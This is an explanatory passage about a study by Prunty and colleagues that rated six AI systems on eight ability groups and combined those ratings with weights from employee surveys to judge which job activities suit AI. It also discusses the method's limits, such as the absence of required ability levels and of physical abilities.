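Prunty and colleagues used the method to help employers decide which work to give AI. They wrote rubrics for their own set of 18 abilities, dropped two that their AI raters could not rate consistently, and merged the rest into eight, including language, social cognition and action planning. Their 19,535 questions included some from PlanBench. They then profiled six AI systems.

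They also surveyed 410 employees in six kinds of work, from warehouses to programming. Each employee chose the five most important activities in their job and designed an imaginary "robot helper" for each one by sharing 100 points among the five abilities it would need most. An AI system's suitability for an activity is the geometric mean of its abilities, weighted by these points, so weak abilities lower it more than they would lower an ordinary average.

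The AI systems' scores varied more between abilities than between companies' models, so an employer's choice of supplier may matter less than its choice of which tasks to hand over. But the activities drew on much the same core of abilities, so the scores may not separate suitable tasks from unsuitable ones very sharply.

The points show how important each ability is relative to the others, but not how much of it the work requires. A hotel receptionist and a court interpreter might both give half their points to language, although the interpreter needs to be far better at it. An AI system could get the same suitability score for both jobs and be good enough for only one. The abilities are also all mental, so the score for a warehouse job doesn't account for lifting.

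Prunty and colleagues accept that the scores don't show whether a system is good enough, and recommend them only for choosing what to try first. Rating examples of the actual work with the same rubrics as the test questions would be better, because it would give each task a required level. But most jobs have no collection of written examples that a language model could rate, so employees would have to rate a great many tasks by hand.
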